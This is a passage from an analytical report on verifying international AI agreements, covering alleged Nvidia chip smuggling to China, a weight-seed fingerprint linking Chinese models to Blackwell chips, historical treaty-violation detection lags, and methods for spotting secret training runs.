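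Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and the third defendant is at large, so much of the account is still alleged. If the indictment is right, the scheme ran for about 29 months before it was exposed. The government had suspicions well before the charges, since it had already put a hold on shipments to the front company.

Other cases involved simpler tricks. Workers at a Houston warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and classified the chips as adapters. A supposed estate agency in Tampa, which had never completed a property deal, bought processors. In Los Angeles, prosecutors say a company labelled its shipments as bound for Singapore and Malaysia, where exports needed no licence at the time, while firms in Hong Kong and China paid for them. The House Select Committee on the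 CCP complains that investigators often start work only after the chips have been transferred.

Prosecutors in Taiwan also searched 12 locations and detained three people over forged export documents in May 2026, according to Kumar and Sahu's *Where Are They Now*. By August, the prosecutors had indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing Blackwell chips had entered China. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that American authorities have since arrested the owner of a California technology company over another $300 million of servers.

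In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. That exemption may leave a gap for Chinese-owned companies based in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into such companies, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

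### Estimating the total

Epoch AI counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in the public allegations by the end of 2025. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 90% of that, so the total would fall sharply if either case proved weaker than it looks.

It also leaves out smuggling that nobody has detected. Epoch AI's researchers assumed that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. After also discounting for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, their median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

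A second estimate, made by multiplying the likely number of dealers inside China by the likely sales of each, was about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. The rough agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, because both depend on guesses with wide ranges and they share some of the same cases.

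### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without bringing them into China. American rules have mainly governed where chips go, not who uses them remotely, so a company in Shenzhen could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia while their owner complied with the law. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that ByteDance was using about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia this way, through a build-out worth more than $2.5 billion.

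US officials have accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, of both buying Blackwell systems and renting time on foreign clouds, according to Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had gained access to high-end chips in Thailand. Evidence that a Chinese model was trained on Blackwell chips is therefore not by itself evidence of smuggling, since the developer could have rented the chips abroad.

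### How a finished model reveals a chip

Until November 2026, the public case that particular Chinese models were made using Blackwell chips rested on unnamed sources and officials who would not explain how they knew. On 12 November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which presents physical evidence he found in the models.

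Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking starting weights. It calculates them from a number called the seed, so the same seed and settings always give the same weights. A chip does this quickly by dividing the work among many parallel workers, called threads, each of which produces its own fixed sequence of numbers. The number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives the counts, at 2,048 threads per core:

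| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 SXM, H200 and H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell GB200 and GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

In a simplified version, the threads fill the weights in turn and start again from the first thread when every thread has had a go. Take weight number 300,000, counting from zero. A B200 has enough threads to reach it in the first round, so it gets the first number from thread 300,000. A Hopper chip runs out of threads and is already on its second round:

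*300,000 − 270,336 = 29,664*

There, the same weight gets the second number from thread 29,664. The two chips start from the same seed but arrange the numbers differently, and the arrangement reveals the thread count.

Training then changes most of the weights, but some barely change. Models have a row of weights for each word or fragment in their vocabulary, and rows for fragments that never appear in the training data can stay almost unchanged. Other weights keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values. In each search, DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and hardware layout, then tested the best match on weights he had left out of the search.

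He also checked two models on real chips. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) reports that a Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 whole rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit, and a Hopper H100 did not. A rented GB200 reproduced the pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### How far to trust the match

With trillions of attempts, some wrong combinations will look good by luck. Statisticians measure how far a result stands above random variation in standard deviations, or sigma. For *N* independent attempts, the best chance result should be roughly:

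*√(2 ln N) = √(2 × ln(6 × 10¹²)) ≈ 7.7 sigma*

DePue puts it at about 8 sigma. His best result for each Blackwell-linked model is at least 49 sigma, and for one model it is 1,385. Even his weakest single test reaches 20 sigma, so luck is not a serious explanation.

He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it agreed with the developer every time. This is good but not conclusive evidence, since a method that was wrong 10% of the time would still get all 24 right about once in 12 tries. One of the more useful checks is Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra, which shows the 152-core pattern and which Nvidia says it trained on GB200 chips for one phase. The method also found no Nvidia pattern in a model that the Chinese company Meituan says it trained entirely on other chips.

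A high sigma cannot distinguish between chips that produce the same pattern, though, and DePue found one other chip that can match Blackwell. AMD's MI300X produces the same layouts when engineers configure it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. Nvidia and AMD chips differ slightly in how they carry out one calculation, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue found 377 values where this should make a difference. The published weights matched Nvidia in 363 of them, AMD in none, and neither in the other 14. For the other five models, the test could not rule out AMD chips, but DePue thinks them very unlikely because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. Using the MI300X would hardly be innocent either, since the United States also restricts its export to China.

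### The six models and the size of the runs

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Matching chips | Estimated number | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April | B200/B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April | GB200/GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June | B200/B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | GB200/GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
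| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October | GB200/GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November | GB200/GB300 | – | – |

There is no separate estimate for Kimi K3.1-Pro. It starts from the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with extra training.

Earlier models from all four companies match Hopper chips, which suggests that the companies changed hardware recently, rather than that a flaw in the analysis makes every Chinese model look like Blackwell. Among the models Unemployment Labs could read, the newest from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still match Hopper. One Moonshot model, posted six weeks before K3, has Hopper-era weights with a small Blackwell part added.

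The chip numbers come from a separate and much rougher calculation:

*chips = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) / (chip speed × 0.35 × length of run)*

The top line is the computing that training takes. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token, or word fragment, and training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. DePue assumed that chips run at 35% of their top speed and that a run lasts two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But a run half as long needs twice as many chips, and DePue says he is not confident in the numbers.

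Even so, these runs are big enough to matter for an AI agreement. Epoch AI's conversions make a Blackwell chip worth about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, 2,500 of them running for 75 days would perform:

*2,500 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 6.5 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations*

That is about 14 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Yet the run would need only 3,000 Blackwell chips, about 1% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

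### What the weights leave open

The pattern identifies the chip that generated the starting weights. A developer could generate those weights on one machine and train on another, so the match is evidence, but not proof, that the companies trained on Blackwell chips. Some press coverage omitted this caveat and reported that the companies had trained on the restricted chips.

The weights also contain nothing about where the chips were, who owned them or how the developer got access. DePue says his findings do not establish whether anyone broke export controls. Sending these chips to China would have required a US licence, and nobody has reported one, but renting them abroad could have been legal.

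None of the four developers seems to have responded publicly to the analysis, and no independent replication has appeared. DePue has released sample weights and test scripts for five models, including the older DeepSeek-V3, so others can repeat those comparisons.

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Its sources said that smugglers had installed the chips in data centres abroad, let inspectors see them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). The report relied on six unnamed people (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*). Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched. When a US official repeated the charge in February,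 Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond (The Decoder, *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*).

DePue's work weakens the case for Nvidia's scepticism about DeepSeek's access to Blackwell chips, but it provides no evidence for the story about dismantled data centres.

### Dating the lag

The developers have not said when they trained these models, so the start dates below are estimates. If The Information was right, DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips by 10 December 2025, and training had probably begun by then. For the other models, subtracting a training run of two to three months from the release date gives the latest likely start. The real lags are probably longer, because developers usually refine and test a model before releasing it.

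| Model | Latest likely start | Official allegation | Release | Technical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Early December 2025 | February 2026, after 2 to 3 months | April 2026, after 4 to 5 months | 11 months |
| MiniMax-M3 | March or April 2026 | None known | June 2026 | 7 to 8 months |
| Kimi K3 | April or May 2026 | July 2026, after 2 to 3 months | July 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Ling-3.1-flash | July or August 2026 | None known | October 2026 | 3 to 4 months |

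These lags are measured from the start of training because there may have been no violation. The US government seems to have reached a finding on the DeepSeek case by February 2026. The official told Reuters (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026) that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, which would rule out a legal rental abroad, but would not say how the government knew. DePue's public evidence supports only a suspicion of a breach, because it does not rule out the innocent explanation.

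The lags are shorter for later models mostly because DePue published all his results on the same day. A model released in October therefore had less time to go unnoticed than one released in April.

His method worked because the developers had published their weights. If a government trained a model in secret and kept the weights on its own servers, he would have nothing to search unless someone leaked or stole a copy. The official who spoke to Reuters expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before releasing its model. If DeepSeek tried, it missed this one. Now that the method is public, a developer could evade it by generating the starting weights on a permitted chip and doing all the training on Blackwell, at almost no extra cost.

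## How long the violations lasted and what ended them

A US official accused DeepSeek of using banned chips within about three months of the likely start of training, while proof of the Soviet whaling fraud took 45 years to become public. The table lists these with the other cases. Many of the dates are approximate, and the two chip cases concern American law, not a treaty.

| Case | Start | Suspicion | Finding | Exposure | Admission | What gave it away | People involved | Verification in force |
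|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | 1948 | Early 1950s | None formal; Norwegian charge in 1960 | 1993 | 1993 | Presidential adviser, then hidden records | Crews of several fleets, ministry staff | Own reports and inspectors; foreign observers from 1972 |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1975 | 1980 (one site), 1989–90 (programme) | 1992 | 1992 | Anthrax outbreak, then a defector | About 25,000 in Biopreparat alone | None |
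| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1981 or 1982 | July 1983 | July 1983 | By January 1984 | 1989 | Satellite photographs | Builders, military, planners | National technical means |
| 9M729 missile | Late 2000s | Not public | By 2014 | 2018 | None | Flight tests | Design bureau, missile units | National technical means; inspections ended in 2001 |
| Iraq's calutrons | About 1982 | By early 1991 | Mid-1991 | July 1991 | July 1991 | Defector, then inspectors | Scientists, plant staff | IAEA checks of declared material |
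| North Korea's plutonium declaration | May 1992 | 1992 | 1992 | Early 1993 | None known | Isotopes in samples | Plant staff, officials | IAEA checks of declared material |
| Iran's centrifuge work | 1985 (clear breach from 1991) | 1990s | 2003 | 2003 | 2003 | Exiles, then particles in samples | Researchers, foreign smugglers | IAEA checks of declared material |
| Iran's Amad Plan | About 1999 | Not public | 2004 | 2011 | None | Documents that reached US intelligence | Weapons scientists | IAEA checks of declared material |
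| Fordow plant | 2006 or 2007 | Not public | Early 2009 | September 2009 | Plant only, 2009 | Western intelligence | Tunnellers, engineers | IAEA checks of declared material |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | Not public | Spring 2007 | April 2008 | None | Photographs from inside | Syrian and North Korean staff | IAEA checks of declared material |
| CFC-11 | 2013 | 2016 | November 2017 | May 2018 | Partial, 2018 | Air measurements | Workers at many small factories | Governments' own reports |
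| Super Micro servers (alleged) | October 2023 | By late 2025 | By March 2026 | March 2026 | One guilty plea, October 2026 | Not public | Sellers, brokers, a front company | Export licences, site checks |
| DeepSeek-V4 | December 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 | November 2026 (chip type only) | None | Unnamed sources, then the weights | Developer, chip suppliers | Export licences |

Natanz is not in the table because building the plant broke no rule that bound Iran at the time.

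In the eleven treaty cases, the time from the start of a violation to a finding averages about seven years, with a median of six. These figures use the midpoint where a case has a range. They count 15 years for the Soviet biological programme and 11 for whaling, where the Norwegian charge is the nearest thing to a finding. Counting whaling until its exposure instead raises the average to ten years and leaves the median at six.

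### Four possible explanations

Large sites were easier to detect only when the shape of the building revealed its purpose. The Krasnoyarsk radar, a giant antenna facing inland, had one of the shortest lags. Syria's reactor was also a large building above ground, but it took six years to detect, and the Soviet biological programme, which occupied 40 to 50 sites, took 15. Satellites could photograph all of these places. North Korea's false declaration, by contrast, was exposed by specks of plutonium.

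A secret that more people share should also leak sooner. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this idea into a formula. If each of *N* people has a small chance *p* of exposing the secret in a given year, on purpose or by accident, then:

*yearly chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from 4 to 245 in a million. For Biopreparat's 25,000 staff, the lowest value implies a leak about once in ten years, and the highest makes a leak in the first year almost certain. Pasechnik defected after more than 14 years, so only the low value is plausible here. Grimes deliberately made that value low by assuming that everyone in each agency knew the secret. The three scandals are also weak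 evidence of how often a Soviet scientist would talk, because they all came out and all happened in a country with a free press.

The formula fits the whaling fleets less well. Entire crews watched the illegal catches for decades, and those who objected complained to their own ministry. The number of insiders seems to have mattered less than whether one of them could safely reach an outsider who would act. Pasechnik was visiting France, and Yablokov spoke after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

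Giving inspectors access has had mixed results. IAEA staff visited Tuwaitha about twice a year without discovering the calutrons, yet they detected violations in North Korea within months and in post-war Iraq within 51 days. In both successes they had something specific to check, a plutonium sample in North Korea and a defector's description in Iraq. Baker divides the search for secret nuclear sites into two tasks, finding a reason to suspect a place and then resolving the suspicion. Inspectors are good at the second task, but Baker concludes that the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies for the first and has no reliable substitute.

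The last explanation is that some violations looked much like a lawful activity from outside. Soviet fleets also caught whales legally, and a laboratory can grow anthrax for a vaccine. In both cases outsiders were suspicious within about five years but stayed unsure for many more. The ABM Treaty specified where an early-warning radar could stand, so the Krasnoyarsk radar could not easily pass as lawful, and American agencies agreed at once that it was illegal. CFC-11 also leaks lawfully from old foam, but those leaks should have been shrinking, so they could not explain rising emissions for long.

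Iraq's calutrons had no such twin, yet they lasted nine years because hardly anyone was looking for them. A twin therefore helps explain why outsiders were slow to become sure of a violation, but not why they were slow to suspect one. Chance played a large part in when they became suspicious, as when an émigré newspaper printed a vague report about Sverdlovsk. Eleven cases are too few to rank the four explanations confidently, especially since most cases involve several at once.

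### How well the strongest systems have done

In 2023 Baker reviewed three groups of nuclear agreements and found that the strongest widely used verification system in each had no known major failure. These systems were IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections under the main US–Russian missile treaties, and the network of about 300 sensors that monitors for nuclear tests. The sensors detected all six North Korean tests. Earlier, weaker systems did worse; under ordinary safeguards agreements, the IAEA failed to notice secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

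Baker acknowledged that few states had tested the stronger systems. Iran was the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons with the Additional Protocol in operation. Evaluations under the protocol are also slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared material or activities.

As far as anyone knows, Baker's main finding still holds, but later events make it less reassuring. Baker counted the INF Treaty among the strong systems and tentatively judged American monitoring of it adequate. But the treaty's inspections ended in 2001, years before Russia first tested the 9M729, so detecting that violation depended on satellites and other remote monitoring. The United States detected the missile but could not prevent its deployment.

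Other strong verification systems stopped operating. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, and nobody outside the country has verified its highly enriched uranium since June 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*). Neither event was a failure of detection, but a system's good record of catching cheats covers only the years in which states accept its checks, and a state that wants to cheat can leave first.

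The strong systems are also unusual. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight.

### What ended the violations

Finding a violation rarely ended it quickly. The Syrian reactor was an exception, because Israel bombed it within months. Chinese authorities raided the first CFC-11 plants eight months after the finding, but the Soviet Union took six years to agree to dismantle its radar. Russia kept the 9M729 missile, and the INF Treaty ended. Soviet illegal whaling had already stopped by the time it was exposed.

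Koch and colleagues compared the disputes over the radar, Iraq and North Korea with Germany's evasion of the disarmament clauses of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. Of the four cases, only the radar dispute ended both successfully and peacefully. They suggest that the most important factor may be which side cared more about the outcome. German leaders wanted to restore their country's power, while Britain and France were tired of enforcing the treaty by 1927. In the radar dispute, the United States held out longer than the Soviet Union.

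They also conclude that agreements between two states are easier to enforce than those with many members, and they doubt that America's allies would have pressed Moscow for six years over the radar. CFC-11, which they did not study, is a counterexample, because the Montreal Protocol has many members and emissions still fell within two years of the finding. But the case supports their point about stakes, since the Chinese government had little reason to protect a few illegal factories.

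### The hazard rate

The average lag is a poor guide to how likely an outsider is to catch a violation early. For that, statisticians use a hazard rate, which here is the chance per unit of time that a violation still hidden is detected. Suppose the rate is a constant *h* per year. If *t* years consist of *n* short intervals, the violation escapes detection in each with a chance of about 1 − *ht/n*, and in all of them with that number multiplied by itself *n* times. As the intervals get shorter, the result approaches exp(−*ht*). So:

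*chance of detection by time t = 1 − exp(−ht)*

*mean lag = 1/h*

Eight years is a reasonable round figure for the mean, since the treaty cases average seven or ten years depending on how whaling is counted. It gives *h* = 1/8 = 0.125:

*within three months: 1 − exp(−0.125 × 0.25) ≈ 3%*

*within two years: 1 − exp(−0.125 × 2) ≈ 22%*

Under the model, half of all violations would stay hidden for more than five and a half years, and outsiders would find 46% within five years. Outsiders found five of the eleven treaty cases (45%) in about that time. The match is good, but it is weak support for the model because many other curves would also fit eleven roughly dated cases.

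Economists have applied the same approach to illegal price-fixing. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated from US Justice Department cases that a cartel had at most a 13% to 17% chance of being caught in a given year. The eight-year mean duration implies a chance of about 12% a year.

The chance that a real violation will come to light in the next year changes over time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* instead models leaks as a "memoryless" process with a constant rate, under which a violation in its twentieth year is as likely to come to light in the next year as one that has just begun. Atmospheric monitoring could not have detected the first illegal CFC-11 plant, but it could detect the emissions of many. The United States had no Hexagon satellite in orbit for over a year around the time construction of the radar began. The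 collapse of the Soviet Union led to the exposure of both the whaling and the biological weapons, so those two exposures were not independent.

When the rate changes, the formula needs the rate added up over the whole period in place of *ht*. Grimes's original paper mistakenly multiplied the latest rate by the elapsed time, so the total chance of exposure appeared to fall after a few decades as conspirators died. That total cannot fall, because a secret that has come out cannot become hidden again, and Grimes (2016) replaced the formula in *Correction*.

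The same average lag can conceal very different chances of early detection. All three of these invented patterns have a mean of eight years:

| Pattern | Detected within 3 months | Detected within 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 3% | 22% |
| No chance in the first year, then a constant rate | 0% | 13% |
| Half are easy to detect (mean 1 year), half are hard (mean 15 years) | 12% | 49% |

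The 3% figure is therefore much less certain than the eight-year average it is based on, and estimates for short violations, such as a training run, depend on the same part of the curve as that figure.

### Violations missing from the record

The table contains only detected violations, which tends to make the lags look too short. If a large number of violations had all begun ten years ago, with a true mean lag of eight years, outsiders would by now have detected 71% of them, after an average of four years, and the other 29% would be missing from the table.

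This affects any comparison between old and recent cases. The five treaty violations that began before 1990 took an average of 11 years to reach a finding, and the six that began later took an average of four. Much of that difference could be due to later violations that have not yet been found. Even if the true mean were still 11 years, violations that began 20 years ago and have since come to light would average only about seven. Six cases are too few to show whether the rest of the difference is a real improvement.

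Missing cases do not always shorten the average, though. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us ...?*, consider cartels that have been forming at a steady rate for a very long time. Each year, every cartel has the same chance *k* of collapsing by itself and the same chance *q* of being discovered if it survives. The authorities then discover an equal share of cartels of every age, so the discovered ones last exactly as long on average as the rest:

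*average life = 1 / (k + q − kq)*

If *k* is 5% and *q* is 10%, the average life is 6.9 years for both groups. Estimating the chance of discovery from that average would give 14.5% a year, because the figure also includes cartels that collapsed. Harrington and Wei say many researchers have made this mistake. Similarly, a discovery rate for treaty violations based on known cases is probably too high if some states give up their violations before anyone notices.

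When cartels differ from one another, the bias can go either way, because well-hidden cartels and those that collapse too quickly to attract attention are both less likely to be in the data. Harrington and Wei found that the bias for cartels was modest. It could be larger for treaty violations, since a government can hide a programme behind military secrecy and border controls that companies lack.

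A second bias makes lags look longer. Writers tend to study famous failures, and a violation stopped early leaves little to write about. Koch and colleagues concede that their four cases might be a skewed sample, but reply that few arms control agreements have never been violated. That supports their claim that violations are common, but it does not show how many were caught early.

### Taiwan's unfinished bomb

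The United States intervened in Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons programme before it produced a bomb. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, started the programme in 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test, according to Cheung in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. It operated under the cover of civilian research at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research and used a reactor from Canada. Taiwan still needed a plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel.

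American intelligence concluded in 1972 that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make a nuclear bomb. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) published the diplomatic records of what followed. By September 1976, the State Department believed it had "conclusive evidence" of a secret effort to acquire separation technology. Taiwan promised that month to stop all such work. Between January and April 1977, American experts and an IAEA inspector found more suspicious activity at a Taiwanese research institute, so Washington demanded changes to its research. In 1978, an American team saw signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme, and Taiwan made another promise.

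Taiwan did not keep its promises. In 1985 a powerful general, Hau Pei-tsun, ordered the institute to develop the ability to produce weapons within three to six months of a decision to do so, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. Taiwan was also building a secret separation plant.

By then the CIA had an informant, the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi. He had begun reporting regularly in 1984, meeting a CIA officer every few months in safe houses around Taipei and photographing documents. In January 1988 the CIA took him and his family to the United States. American officials soon inspected the site and insisted that Taiwan dismantle the plant and close the reactor. Taiwan, which had not yet separated any plutonium, complied, and workers filled the plant with 50 truckloads of concrete. News of the secret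 plant reached the public that March, though Taiwan denied that it had planned to make weapons (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1988).

Taiwan was caught early only in the sense that it had no bomb. The programme was about ten years old when the State Department had conclusive evidence and 22 when it ended, so adding it to the table would raise the average lag. However, new suspicions arose only four to seven months after the promise of September 1976. A measure of success should therefore include how close the violator came to what the treaty forbids, as well as how many years passed.

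Chang was crucial in 1988, but he was not a spy in the 1970s, so the earlier discoveries must have had other sources. The United States could also send its own experts into the laboratories, because Taiwan relied on it for military protection and power-reactor fuel. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained of treatment "which few other countries would tolerate". The Soviet Union or Iraq would not have tolerated such treatment in peacetime.

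### Whether hiding is becoming easier

These lags are all historical, and Allison and Herzog argued in December 2025 that concealment of secret nuclear weapons programmes may now improve faster than detection. AI models could replace some of the experts such a programme needs, and 3D printing could reduce the need for conspicuous factories and imported parts. Companies continuously improve these technologies because the tools have many profitable uses. Detection equipment has a small market, and governments tend to improve it only after a crisis.

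Their model gives concealment a score of 20 and detection a score of 50. Concealment then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a limit of 120, while detection rises in steps. The chance of detecting a programme depends on the gap between them:

*chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × gap))*

The gap is the concealment score minus the detection score. At today's −30, detection is almost certain. It falls to 55% when the scores are equal and to about 12% when concealment is ten points ahead. Even in the slowest scenario, concealment overtakes detection after about six years unless governments invest more. These are the chances that at least one secret programme goes undetected over ten years:

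| Initial doubling time of concealment | Usual improvements in detection | Large, early improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

In the fastest scenario, the risk rises to 76% if easier concealment also tempts more states to try, and large investments in detection reduce it only to 59%. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then do better to restrict the technology or give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

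They describe the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and the percentages depend heavily on scores they chose. Their "hazard rate", which they set at 5% a year, measures how often states begin secret programmes, whereas the one above measures how soon others detect them. They support the 5% figure partly by counting programmes discovered since 1991, so it too leaves out any that nobody found.

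The equation does not support their claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. When concealment is far ahead, this change lowers the chance of escaping detection only from 90% to 85%, a reduction of about 6%.

The argument about incentives is plausible and does not depend on these numbers. The historical cases are no test of it, because every nuclear violation in the table began before 2008, long before anyone could have used a modern AI model to help hide one.

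## What signs a secret frontier training run would give

Most of the historical violations were discovered through physical evidence or through a person who knew the secret. A training run also involves people who could reveal it, but it gives off nothing distinctive and produces a set of files. How visible it would be depends on its size and on whether it takes place in a hidden data centre or one inspectors already know about.

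### Buildings, power and heat

The largest data centres, which draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts, are fairly easy to recognise from above once someone knows where they are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the equipment to look for around the main hall: electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers with large round fans. A warehouse may have a similar roof, but it has loading bays instead of this equipment.

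Analysts can estimate a site's power use by counting its cooling units. For Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 200,000 AI chips, this method gives 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published capacity is 300. Photographs can also contradict what a company says. In April 2025 the builders of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. A photograph taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion that August.

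In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres, because many of the buildings look generic and smaller ones fit inside ordinary commercial premises. American analysts had the same difficulty finding the Krasnoyarsk radar.

An image also cannot show what a data centre computes, since the chips are indoors and can do both legal and forbidden work. Thermal images from HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish warm areas 3.5 metres across, which might reveal whether equipment is running but not what it is running. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by banning undeclared large data centres, so that the building itself would be the violation, as at Krasnoyarsk.

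Smaller sites are much harder to find. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 1,000 of them need only 0.7 megawatts, plus some for cooling. In the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and colleagues rate how useful various methods would be for checking on another country:

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Satellites | Power monitoring | Chip sales records | Whistleblowers |
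|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | No | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | No | No | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | No | No | Very useful | Very useful |

These times assume chips run at peak speed. At 40% of peak, a more realistic rate, the runs would take two and a half times as long. Either way, a site too small for satellites to identify reliably could exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP within weeks or months.

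A run of 10^26 FLOP would be more conspicuous. Finishing it in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s running at 40% of peak performance, and they would draw 23 megawatts before cooling. That is a large industrial load, but smaller than that of the data centres the Federation of American Scientists studied. A state could also place the chips at a site that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit places such as aluminium smelters to check that nobody has converted them.

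### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing on chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. A state can choose among thousands of buildings for a data centre, but it has few places to buy advanced chips. Only a handful of companies can make them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States, Samsung in South Korea and SMIC in China (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

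The accounting would resemble the IAEA's calculation for nuclear material:

*missing chips = chips made − chips found in declared data centres − chips confirmed destroyed*

Inspectors would compare the number of chips in factory and sales records with the number in declared data centres, then use cameras and return visits to make sure no chips were removed. Scher and colleagues think this would expose even secret government projects, since most would have bought their chips through a traceable supplier at some point.

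The chip count would have to be very accurate. Suppose factories had made a million H100s, and inspectors found 940,000 and confirmed that 40,000 had been destroyed. The missing 20,000 are only 2% of the total, but at 40% of peak speed they could perform 10^24 operations in a day and a half.

Inspectors also need to know that they are counting real chips. In the alleged Super Micro fraud, dummy servers and moved stickers fooled visitors. Inspectors could instead check a chip's location remotely, by having a server at a known place send the chip a message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, but someone who extracts the key could answer from another machine. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes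 recognising each chip by the characteristics of its hardware. In small tests, this method re-identified up to 100% of chips, which is promising, but it is unclear how well it would work on hundreds of thousands.

China's domestic production is the main gap in this scheme. American and Taiwanese records can help establish what China bought abroad, but SMIC manufactures chips in China and Huawei sells its own AI processors. Inspectors would have to get production figures for these chips from companies in the country they were inspecting. The Soviet Union similarly controlled both its whaling fleets and the reports of their catches, which it falsified. Inspectors would probably need to be stationed permanently at Chinese factories, and even that would not account for chips produced or smuggled before they arrived.

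### People who know

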